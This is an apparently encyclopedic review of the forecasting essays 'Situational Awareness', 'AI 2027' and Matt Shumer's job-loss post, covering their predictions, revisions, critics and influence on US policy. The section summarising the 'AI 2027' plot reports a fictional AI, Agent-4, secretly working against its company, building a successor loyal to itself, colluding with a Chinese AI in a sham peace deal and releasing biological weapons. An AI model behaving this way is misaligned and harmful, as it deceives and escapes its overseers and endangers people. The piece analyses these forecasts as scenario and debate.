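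Aschenbrenner considered longer thinking the most promising gain. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. Extrapolating from experiments on the board game Hex, he guessed that using 10,000 times more computation for thinking might improve a model as much as using 1,000 times more for training.

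Aschenbrenner expected these gains together to turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague, able to work alone on a project for weeks. He defined AGI as a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he called its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that hundreds of millions of copies could then do AI research, make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and produce superintelligence by the end of the decade.

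Adding up the growth in effective compute is simple, but converting it into abilities is hard. Nobody has measured how much effective compute separates a high-school student from a research engineer, and Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison with schoolchildren was imperfect. He also acknowledged that the laboratories were running out of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, while one large archive of the web held about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", though he expected the laboratories to find a way round the problem. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he wrote without this caution that "we are on course for AGI by 2027". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's claim rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

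### Spies, secrecy and "The Project"

If AI would soon decide which country was strongest, other countries would try to steal it. They could steal a finished model by copying its weights, but in the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worried even more about algorithmic secrets, because the laboratories were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI. He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much to China as a computer 10 to 100 times larger. He wrote that thousands of employees knew them and that people discussed them at parties in San Francisco. He also quoted Andreessen, who assumed that Chinese spies had fully penetrated the American laboratories and were downloading their research every night.

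Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. To prevent this, he wanted data centres with no outside connection, guarded like military bases. Researchers would have security clearances and work in sealed rooms, and the National Security Agency would constantly carry out test attacks. He thought only the government could provide all of this.

He also argued that secrecy mattered for safety because it would help protect the American lead. If the United States was one or two years ahead when AI began to improve itself, it could slow down and check that the systems were under control. With a lead of a month or two, it would have to rush.

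In *IV. The Project*, he expected the government to respond to AI as suddenly as it had to the pandemic. In late February 2020, he was buying masks and betting against the stock market while New York's mayor encouraged people to go to the theatre. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. He thought Washington would start taking AI seriously around 2026 or 2027, and that a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028.

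Aschenbrenner imagined the project as a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's. It would not have to involve nationalisation. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would join. The United States would offer other countries, including dictatorships, a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves.

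Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command is the strongest in the chapter. A democracy doesn't let a company's chief executive command nuclear weapons, so if superintelligence is as powerful as the AI labs believe, it is odd to leave the labs in charge of it. But this argument depends on the earlier chapters being right about how powerful AI will become, and how soon.

### The readers, and a Manhattan Project for AGI

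The essay spread fastest among people who build or finance technology. It became required reading in Silicon Valley, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). Within weeks, Axios summarized it in ten points in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), calling it an eye-opening synthesis of industry conversations but warning that much of it was speculation.

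In September 2024 Ivanka Trump recommended "Situational Awareness" on X. She held no office, so her post is evidence only that the essay had reached Donald Trump's family while he was running for president.

On November 19, 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the election, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. The Commission was created by Congress to advise it on relations with China, and can recommend laws but not make them. The first of its 32 recommendations, quoted by MeriTalk, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is a higher standard than Aschenbrenner's, since his AGI only has to replace an AI researcher. The Commission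 also recommended multi-year contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need.

The recommendation resembles the government project in Aschenbrenner's essay, which influential people had been passing around for five months, but it does not name the essay. Beyond that resemblance, only the timing links the two. The evidence that Aschenbrenner made the idea respectable is slightly better. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, says that Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with his essay. This claim concerns his influence on public debate, and the report's writers share many of his views about security.

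A commission whose job is to study competition with China could easily have taken the Manhattan Project as a model without Aschenbrenner's influence. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells software to the military, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Critics complained that the commission had produced very little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. By December 2026 Congress had not created the programme.

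In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright also repeatedly likened the AI race to the Manhattan Project. That November 24, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform where researchers could train AI models and run AI agents, to speed up work in fields such as energy, materials and biology.

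The Genesis Mission has little in common with the project Aschenbrenner described. It is meant to apply AI to science, and the private laboratories keep their models, staff and independence. The order does not mention him, and its comparison to the Manhattan Project has a more obvious origin. The Energy Department and its national laboratories grew out of that project, as the order points out. As with the Commission, only timing links the essay to the Mission, and the link is weaker here because the proposals are so different.

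The government's behaviour in 2026 was closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast. That June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, treating a company's product as a matter of national security, as he had predicted. But the department acted through export controls after Anthropic had built the models, and no reports trace the decision to the essay.

### The dated predictions in late 2026

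Aschenbrenner's forecasts about model ability have been largely accurate. He expected machines to "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 and to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. By late 2026 models had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

He also correctly predicted that models would reason for longer before answering. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to do this, in September 2024, three months after the essay, and its competitors later released similar models. He had left OpenAI only that spring, so he may have been drawing on inside knowledge, though he wrote that he had used only public information, his own ideas and gossip.

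Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 is not yet due. The best evidence that he may be right is METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. Outsiders can't check his projection that effective compute would grow by five orders of magnitude, because AI companies no longer publish how much their algorithms have improved.

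Aschenbrenner expected AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue by 2025 or 2026. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that annual rate by July 2026. The forecast was right if Aschenbrenner meant the whole industry, but too early by roughly a factor of two if he meant a single AI laboratory.

Aschenbrenner's spending forecasts have held up surprisingly well. He expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026, when many people thought the boom was near its peak. Deloitte estimated that AI data centres alone would cost $400 billion that year. *Supersonic Tsunami*, an investor's newsletter and a weaker source, put the planned capital spending of five large American cloud companies at about $690 billion, most of it for AI. It is too early to judge his forecast of $2 trillion for 2028, which is about twice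 what Deloitte considers possible.

Aschenbrenner also expected the largest training cluster to need about 10 gigawatts by 2028, the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Analysts at SemiAnalysis consider it realistic for SpaceX to have 10 gigawatts in 2027. But a company's total capacity may be spread over several sites and may serve customers as well as train models.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that American electricity production would grow by tens of percent by 2030 looks like the one most likely to be wrong. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the essay, cites an S&P Global estimate that data centres drew 22 percent more power from the grid in 2025, but they started from a small share of the total. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres worldwide would use roughly 500 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025. Even if all of that growth happened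 in the United States, meeting it would raise American production by only about 12 percent.

Aschenbrenner foresaw where much of the power would come from. He argued that American natural gas was the quickest way to power the clusters, despite the cloud companies' climate promises, and Meta has since ordered ten gas plants for a single site in Louisiana. He also warned against building in the Gulf monarchies, asking, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" Developers are now building a data-centre complex in the UAE that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts.

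Aschenbrenner's forecast that China would steal the central methods of American AI ran to June 2026, and nobody can properly judge whether it came true. There is no public proof of such a theft, but a successful one could stay secret. He had expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The best Chinese models were only months behind in late 2026, which could mean that the secrets leaked or that Chinese researchers did not need them. He had presented the leak as certain, which the evidence available in 2024 did not justify.

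### Did the essay feed an arms race?

Critics objected that Aschenbrenner had helped to create the danger he described, because a race becomes more likely when influential people call it inevitable. They argued that if each government believes the other is about to build a decisive weapon, both will hurry, and neither will want to pause for safety tests.

He had anticipated this, and wrote that his main claim, that the government would step in whether anyone liked it or not, was "not normative, but descriptive". But he also advocated the project in the same chapter, calling it the only sane option and writing that an earlier start would be better. The descriptive claim was overstated too, because nobody could know in 2024 that such a project was inevitable.

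Aschenbrenner's better defence is that he wanted a large lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to work on safety, and that he wanted a treaty-like bargain with other countries. *America's Superintelligence Project* supports him on one point, judging that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, leaving security to the companies narrows the American lead without calming the race.

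The Commission's recommendation shows why the critics were still right to worry. It asks Congress to fund a race to acquire AGI, but it doesn't make the money depend on safety or offer rivals anything. If the commissioners took the idea from Aschenbrenner, they left out the parts that were supposed to make the race survivable. But he did not start the rivalry with China. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, twenty months before his essay.

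### The fund

The other objection concerns money. Aschenbrenner had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI when the essay came out, as Axios noted that June, though people often describe him as having turned the essay into a hedge fund. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, bought shares in companies that would profit if he was right, including, according to Fortune (2026), power producers.

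This gave him a financial interest in being believed. If readers at investment firms or in government invested heavily in chips and power stations, his holdings would rise whether or not AGI arrived. The essay also advertised his judgement to potential clients. But someone who sincerely believed the forecast would probably invest the same way, and he stood to lose heavily if spending slowed. His interest is a reason to check his figures. Those on spending, which he had the most to gain from exaggerating, are among the most accurate.

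The fund gained more than 1,000 percent in its first two years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Son cites. It borrowed much of the money it invested, with reported leverage of up to 400 percent. In July 2026 chip stocks fell and the banks demanded more collateral, so Aschenbrenner had to sell the fund's publicly traded shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. Son reports that assets dropped from a peak of $45 billion to about $10 billion. The *Financial Times* put the fund's earlier size at more than $20 billion, and the two figures may differ because only one includes borrowed money.

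By August he was investing again, with a $400 million bet reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the end of September the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. The shares fell 58 percent in October, though he may have sold before then, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

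Aschenbrenner told investors that his fund had lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year to September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). Those figures imply that the fund had more than quintupled in the first half. He answered critics of the borrowing with a new rule for the firm: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

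In November 2026 Aschenbrenner's fund managed more than $10 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. An estimated $5 billion of that was a stake in Anthropic, whose shares began trading that month, so the total has probably risen since. He was talking to banks about borrowing again.

Critics on Wall Street called him lucky, and pointed out that he had never managed money before 2024 and had once worked for the charity arm of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. The July collapse supports them on his handling of risk. But neither the collapse nor the fund's earlier gains show whether the essay was right. A fund with that much debt can fail after a few bad weeks even if its forecast for the decade is correct, and chip and power companies would have prospered from the spending even if AI had fallen short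 of expectations. Aschenbrenner had written that no start-up could handle superintelligence, but by late 2026 about half of his fund was invested in a company trying to build it.

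## "AI 2027": a dated forecast, its revisions and its readers in government

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, ten months after "Situational Awareness", is a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is another former OpenAI researcher. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in a livelier style. In one of its two endings, AI exterminates humanity in 2030, which makes it an alarm text, though it has far more research behind it than most.

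Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, according to *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post by Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project. The vice president read the scenario. By the end of 2025, the authors had moved their forecasts later, and critics had declared the whole scenario wrong. In 2026 the authors moved their forecasts earlier again.

### The story and the arithmetic behind it

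"AI 2027" was written one period at a time, starting with mid-2025. When its authors reached an ending, they discarded the draft and began again. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. To avoid singling out a real company, the authors invented OpenBrain, an American laboratory with rivals three to nine months behind it, and a Chinese competitor called DeepCent.

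The plot depends on a feedback loop. OpenBrain uses its AI to do AI research, which produces a better AI, which does the research faster. "AI 2027" measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier" that counts better algorithms but not bigger computers. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Even 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer only quadruple the pace, because the company still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

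| Milestone | Date in the story |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best engineer's coding work, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for every task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

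"AI 2027" bases its date for the superhuman coder largely on measurements by METR, which gives models software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, models would have an 80 percent success rate by March 2027 on tasks that take a person years. "AI 2027" warns that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, when AI begins to have a large effect on its own development.

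In the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company, and someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials then votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending, and 6 to 4 against in the other.

If the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and officials come to trust the successor because its advice is so good. American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace deal, and the joint system they create releases biological weapons.

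In *AI 2027*, if the committee slows down, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with models that reason in plain English, so that people can catch them plotting. The president also shuts down the most advanced projects of five other American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, which ends up with half the world's supply. His AI adviser offers him a compromise with China or an attempt to win outright, and he chooses to try to win, but the AIs negotiate a treaty anyway. Poverty disappears and many diseases become curable, but a tiny group of people controls the machines. *AI 2027* says it is not recommending either ending.

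### The likeliest year and the median

The authors chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year for AI to overtake people. The most likely year, or mode, can come well before the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent, so choosing 2027 did not mean they thought AI would probably overtake people by then.

The AI Futures Project explained the gap by pointing to possible shocks. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 percent chance of happening and delaying AI. Each is unlikely, so a story made up of likely events would include none of them. But if the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so some delay is more likely than not.

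In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the group began drafting, but he moved it to 2028 two months before publication. When the story came out, even the author who expected AGI soonest had a median one year later than the date in the title.

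Readers could easily misread the dates in *AI 2027*. The authors stressed their uncertainty in several places, but they didn't add a note about the most likely year to the introduction until November 2025, and they later admitted that they hadn't reported their medians "very prominently". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, said that people could debate whether the story's dates stood for the median or the mode, so it is understandable that journalists got this wrong.

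### What Vance took from it

Vice President JD Vance brought up the scenario in May 2025, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). He said he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed shortly before. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He said Americans might then find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI. He also hoped the Catholic Church would offer moral leadership on AI, because he thought the government was poorly equipped to do so.

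People who wanted a pause disagreed about the vice president's reaction to "AI 2027". Some thought the scenario had failed with its most important reader, because he came away worried about China rather than about losing control of AI. Others replied that Washington had been treating new technologies as a contest with China for a decade, and that getting a vice president even to consider a pause was a remarkable result for one piece of writing.

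"AI 2027" is clearly meant as a warning against racing, since the race ends in extinction, but it can also be read as a case for staying ahead. China steals OpenBrain's model in February 2027, and the president tries to beat China even in the happier ending. An official could reasonably conclude that the United States should concentrate its computing power, guard its models and keep its lead, much as Aschenbrenner had advised.

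Vance's remark shows that he read the scenario, but he did not give it as a reason for any decision. His views on the race predated it, as his Paris speech that February shows, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. That spring, the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. The AI Futures Project took some comfort from this decision because it suggested that officials listened to advice. In July the administration reversed it.

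### Objections to the model

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, doubted that research could speed up as much as the story requires. "AI 2027" estimates that people working without AI's help would need about a century to reach full superintelligence, and in its story the last stretch takes about a year. Newman appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If 1 percent of the work can't be sped up, the whole can never go more than 100 times faster, however fast the rest becomes. He expected at least one such bottleneck.

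The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argued that once AI does every research task better than the best people, no tasks done at human speed remain to slow it down. He granted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still matter a lot. This is a large concession because a company can copy software in minutes but has to wait for chips.

Peter Johnson, another critic, complained that under one version of the model's time horizon curve, even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. In that version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4 and the third about 3.6, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, no matter where it starts.

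The authors admitted they had put the curve together quickly, but said nobody should apply it to sloths and that a different model had influenced them more. Their reply answers the joke better than the objection. If changing a model's starting point hardly changes its result, most of that result comes from the assumed acceleration and very little from the measurements.

They had also shared a graph of the time horizon that did not match any real run of their model, and replaced it in December 2025. Other corrections they made in July 2025 moved the model's median back by a year and a half.

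### The rival essay

Two weeks after the scenario came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which became the standard alternative to it. They accepted that AI could be as important as electricity but expected its effects to take decades, because new methods have to be turned into products, and people and organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners had to redesign whole buildings.

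Their other main argument was that performance on tests is a poor guide to performance in real use. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that people could stay in control of advanced AI through ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. They wanted governments to make society more resilient, and they opposed policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands.

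The disagreement is over whether AI has to spread through the economy before it can speed up its own development. Kokotajlo's group thought it did not. A laboratory can use AI to write its own code even if hospitals, for example, have not changed their procedures. The AI Futures Project had given the same answer to another critic, who expected companies to need commercial success to pay for further progress. It replied that most of the important work in the story happens in private within about a year, and that investors would surely wait that long.

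In November 2025 the two groups published a joint article on where they agreed. Both thought that AI would remain a normal technology until something like full AGI existed, and that if that arrived soon, the world would not be normal at all. They also agreed that companies should be more transparent and that nobody knew how to guarantee that advanced AI would do what people wanted.

Evidence since then favours Kokotajlo's group on the narrow question of research. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, which is the kind of closed loop the scenario depended on. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about hospitals and factories.

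### GPT-5 and the verdict in Washington

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after months of build-up. On launch day, a fault in the system that chose between its faster and slower versions made it look worse than it was, and many users demanded the old model back. Two days later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that doomers had predicted a rapid take-off in which one company's model improved itself and left the others behind, but that the leading models were performing similarly and kept overtaking each other. He added that this could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

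GPT-5 was a weak test of "AI 2027". In the scenario, the AI agents of mid-2025 bungle simple tasks and have few users, and no company pulls decisively ahead until 2027. Sacks was right that nobody had pulled ahead, but that was consistent with the forecast.

GPT-5 did not mark much of a slowdown in AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought it possible that models would by then complete eight-hour tasks half the time. They did not, and he saw no very large jump. But the length of task that models could complete half the time was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with a long-run average of about 210. Progress on this measure was therefore roughly 50 percent faster than usual that summer, when officials were claiming that events had proved fast progress a myth.

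GPT-5 does not seem to have changed any policy. The administration had agreed to the chip sales to China before the launch, and it was already hostile to safety rules. Disappointment with the model gave officials an argument for policies they had already chosen.

### Later, then sooner

Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and that he now expected AGI around 2030. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario "a work of fiction" when it came out, responded with a post titled *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He reported that Krishnan was angry at having been misled, and complained that *AI 2027* had done OpenAI's marketing for it by making AGI look imminent.

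Marcus also wrote that the United States had built its entire national AI policy around the idea. If he meant this scenario, parts of that policy predated it. Trump signed his order on American AI leadership in January 2025, and the restrictions on chip sales to China began in 2022.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the "AI 2027" forecasters had moved their predicted date for the end of humanity further into the future. The AI Futures Project complained that these articles compared the year previously judged most likely with a new median, and that they attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo. The table compares only medians. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

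| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | They published "AI 2027" |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | They corrected the model, and a trial found that AI tools slowed some programmers |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Lifland had early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | They had published the new model |
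| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Coding agents had improved faster than they expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | They added evidence from revenue and programmers' productivity |
| November 10, 2026 | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, depending on the author | Same range | METR published its estimate for Anthropic |

Their timelines did lengthen, but by less than three years for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland, and they began to shorten again within months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both men brought forward the date when a company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up AI. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August.

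The November revision was much sharper. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Their simplest extrapolation gave July or September, on either side of the story's August date.

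This forecast has obvious weaknesses. It rests mainly on one estimate about one company, and METR itself would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3. The authors published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. One of their other methods gave mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected similar revisions by other people after the METR report, including one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. It also has a section on the many people who remained sceptical.

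### Was it overstated?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. They raised that figure to about 75 percent in July. They had expected the best model to score 85 percent on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65 percent of the predicted speed, the transition that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

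Some of AI 2027's predictions for 2026 were too cautious. It forecast that OpenBrain would have revenue of $35 billion for the year. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, so at least one of them had reached a rate of $50 billion. Alexander's launch summary on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, predicted that the US government would recognise AI's importance in early 2027, perhaps because of its value in cyberwarfare, and form closer ties with the companies. Something very similar began in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House. AI 2027 did worse on China. In its scenario, China starts nationalising its AI research in mid-2026 and gathers its chips beside the world's largest nuclear power plant, but there has been no public sign of either.

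Other forecasters made the same pattern of errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overestimated progress on benchmarks that year, though Lifland and Kokotajlo note that the same group underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd is more bullish than most people, which might have led him to judge bullish forecasts generously, but he had been far too cautious himself. He had predicted that the best models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of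 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

The charge of overstatement holds for some claims in "AI 2027" but not for others. "AI 2027" overstated the coding score, which was not reached by the predicted date. Its month-by-month detail also went beyond what the evidence of 2025 could support, as its authors said. Lifland put the chance that they had correctly guessed the goals of the AI in their scenario at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The central prediction, superintelligence by December 2027, is not yet due.

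The critics who declared AI 2027 wrong in 2025 were more careless about dates than its authors. Marcus wrote that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". That term ends in January 2029, so his claim can't be settled yet either, and he stated it without any uncertainty. Sacks treated one disappointing product as a refutation of forecasts that extended years beyond it.

The authors now say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist by the end of 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. If 2027 passes without either, they will no longer have their best excuse, that they had only named the most likely year.

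### The plan for 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which contains the recommendations it had left out of the scenario and proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would advance slowly and in the open. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes a ban on runaway self-improvement, followed by a cautious decade in which researchers work out how to control AI and governments spread its power widely.

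Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. Aschenbrenner advised nearly the opposite, that companies should guard their algorithms as closely as weapons. Such transparency makes sense if a treaty is in force, because neither side can use what it learns to race ahead. Without a treaty, American companies would be giving China their methods and getting nothing in return. In November the authors themselves listed the theft of those methods among the dangers of building a superhuman researcher soon.

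Axios listed the obstacles: a gridlocked Congress, tension with China, and an administration that had only just come round to the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo expected that his audience was "probably not going to listen", but thought he should recommend what would work. He was right about President Trump, who in September was still set on winning the AI race. No government is known to have adopted the plan.

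In November, when their own forecast put a superhuman researcher perhaps a year away, the authors called for an immediate industry-wide pause or slowdown, to be followed by the international agreement. The July plan had relied on diplomats having time to negotiate the agreement first.

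## The job-loss essays of February 2026: Matt Shumer and Citrini Research

"AI 2027" is mostly about what might happen inside an AI company, but two viral essays in February 2026 focused on what AI might do to office workers. Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, warned that AI would soon be able to do most of the work people do on a screen. About two weeks later Citrini Research, an investment newsletter, imagined how mass layoffs could wreck the economy, and share prices fell the next day. Both essays are alarm texts. Traders clearly noticed Citrini's, but neither essay had much visible effect in Congress.

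### Shumer and February 2020

Shumer heads OthersideAI, which sells the writing assistant HyperWrite. He posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X in the second week of February, and Fortune reprinted a shorter version. He asked readers to remember February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd, and how completely the world changed over the next three weeks. Aschenbrenner had made a similar point by comparison with the same period in 2020. Shumer thought people were again in the "this seems overblown" phase, this time about something "much, much bigger than Covid".

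Shumer's main evidence was his own job. In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), he wrote that he would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to find it finished. The AI had written the code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed the problems it found. A couple of months earlier, he had still needed to guide it. He also quoted the managing partner of a large law firm, who compared using AI to having a team of associates always available.

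The longer version included some evidence from outside his circle. According to a summary of *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. He also quoted OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), which described the model as "instrumental in creating itself".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Shumer wrote that many people in the industry considered this conservative. Shumer himself thought the capability for "massive disruption" could arrive by the end of 2026, though the effects would take longer to spread.

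Shumer's advice was all for individuals, and he asked nothing of governments. He told people to pay $20 a month for the best available model, try it on real work for an hour a day, build up savings and avoid debts that depended on their current salary. He also told parents to stop steering their children towards the usual professional careers.

The post had more than 20 million views within a day and 65 million within two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a reported total of more than 80 million. View counts on X don't measure how many people read a post.

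Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, complained that Shumer's evidence was almost entirely personal and that the comparison with Covid didn't work. A virus spreads whatever institutions do, but a company has to buy AI, fit it into its work and accept liability for its mistakes. Shumer had conceded that regulation and inertia would temporarily slow things down in some industries. A bigger problem is that programming is unusually easy to automate, because running the code shows whether it works. Nobody can test a legal strategy that way, so Shumer's experience with apps was weak evidence about law or medicine.

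The line about Codex was also easy to misread. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) said that headlines claiming Codex had built itself were overstated. OpenAI's staff had used the model to manage deployments, find bugs and handle test results, much as other software companies were doing.

Shumer had a stake in AI. He sold AI software, invested in AI companies and told readers to follow his account for advice on the best models. But he recommended subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, which compete with his own product for customers.

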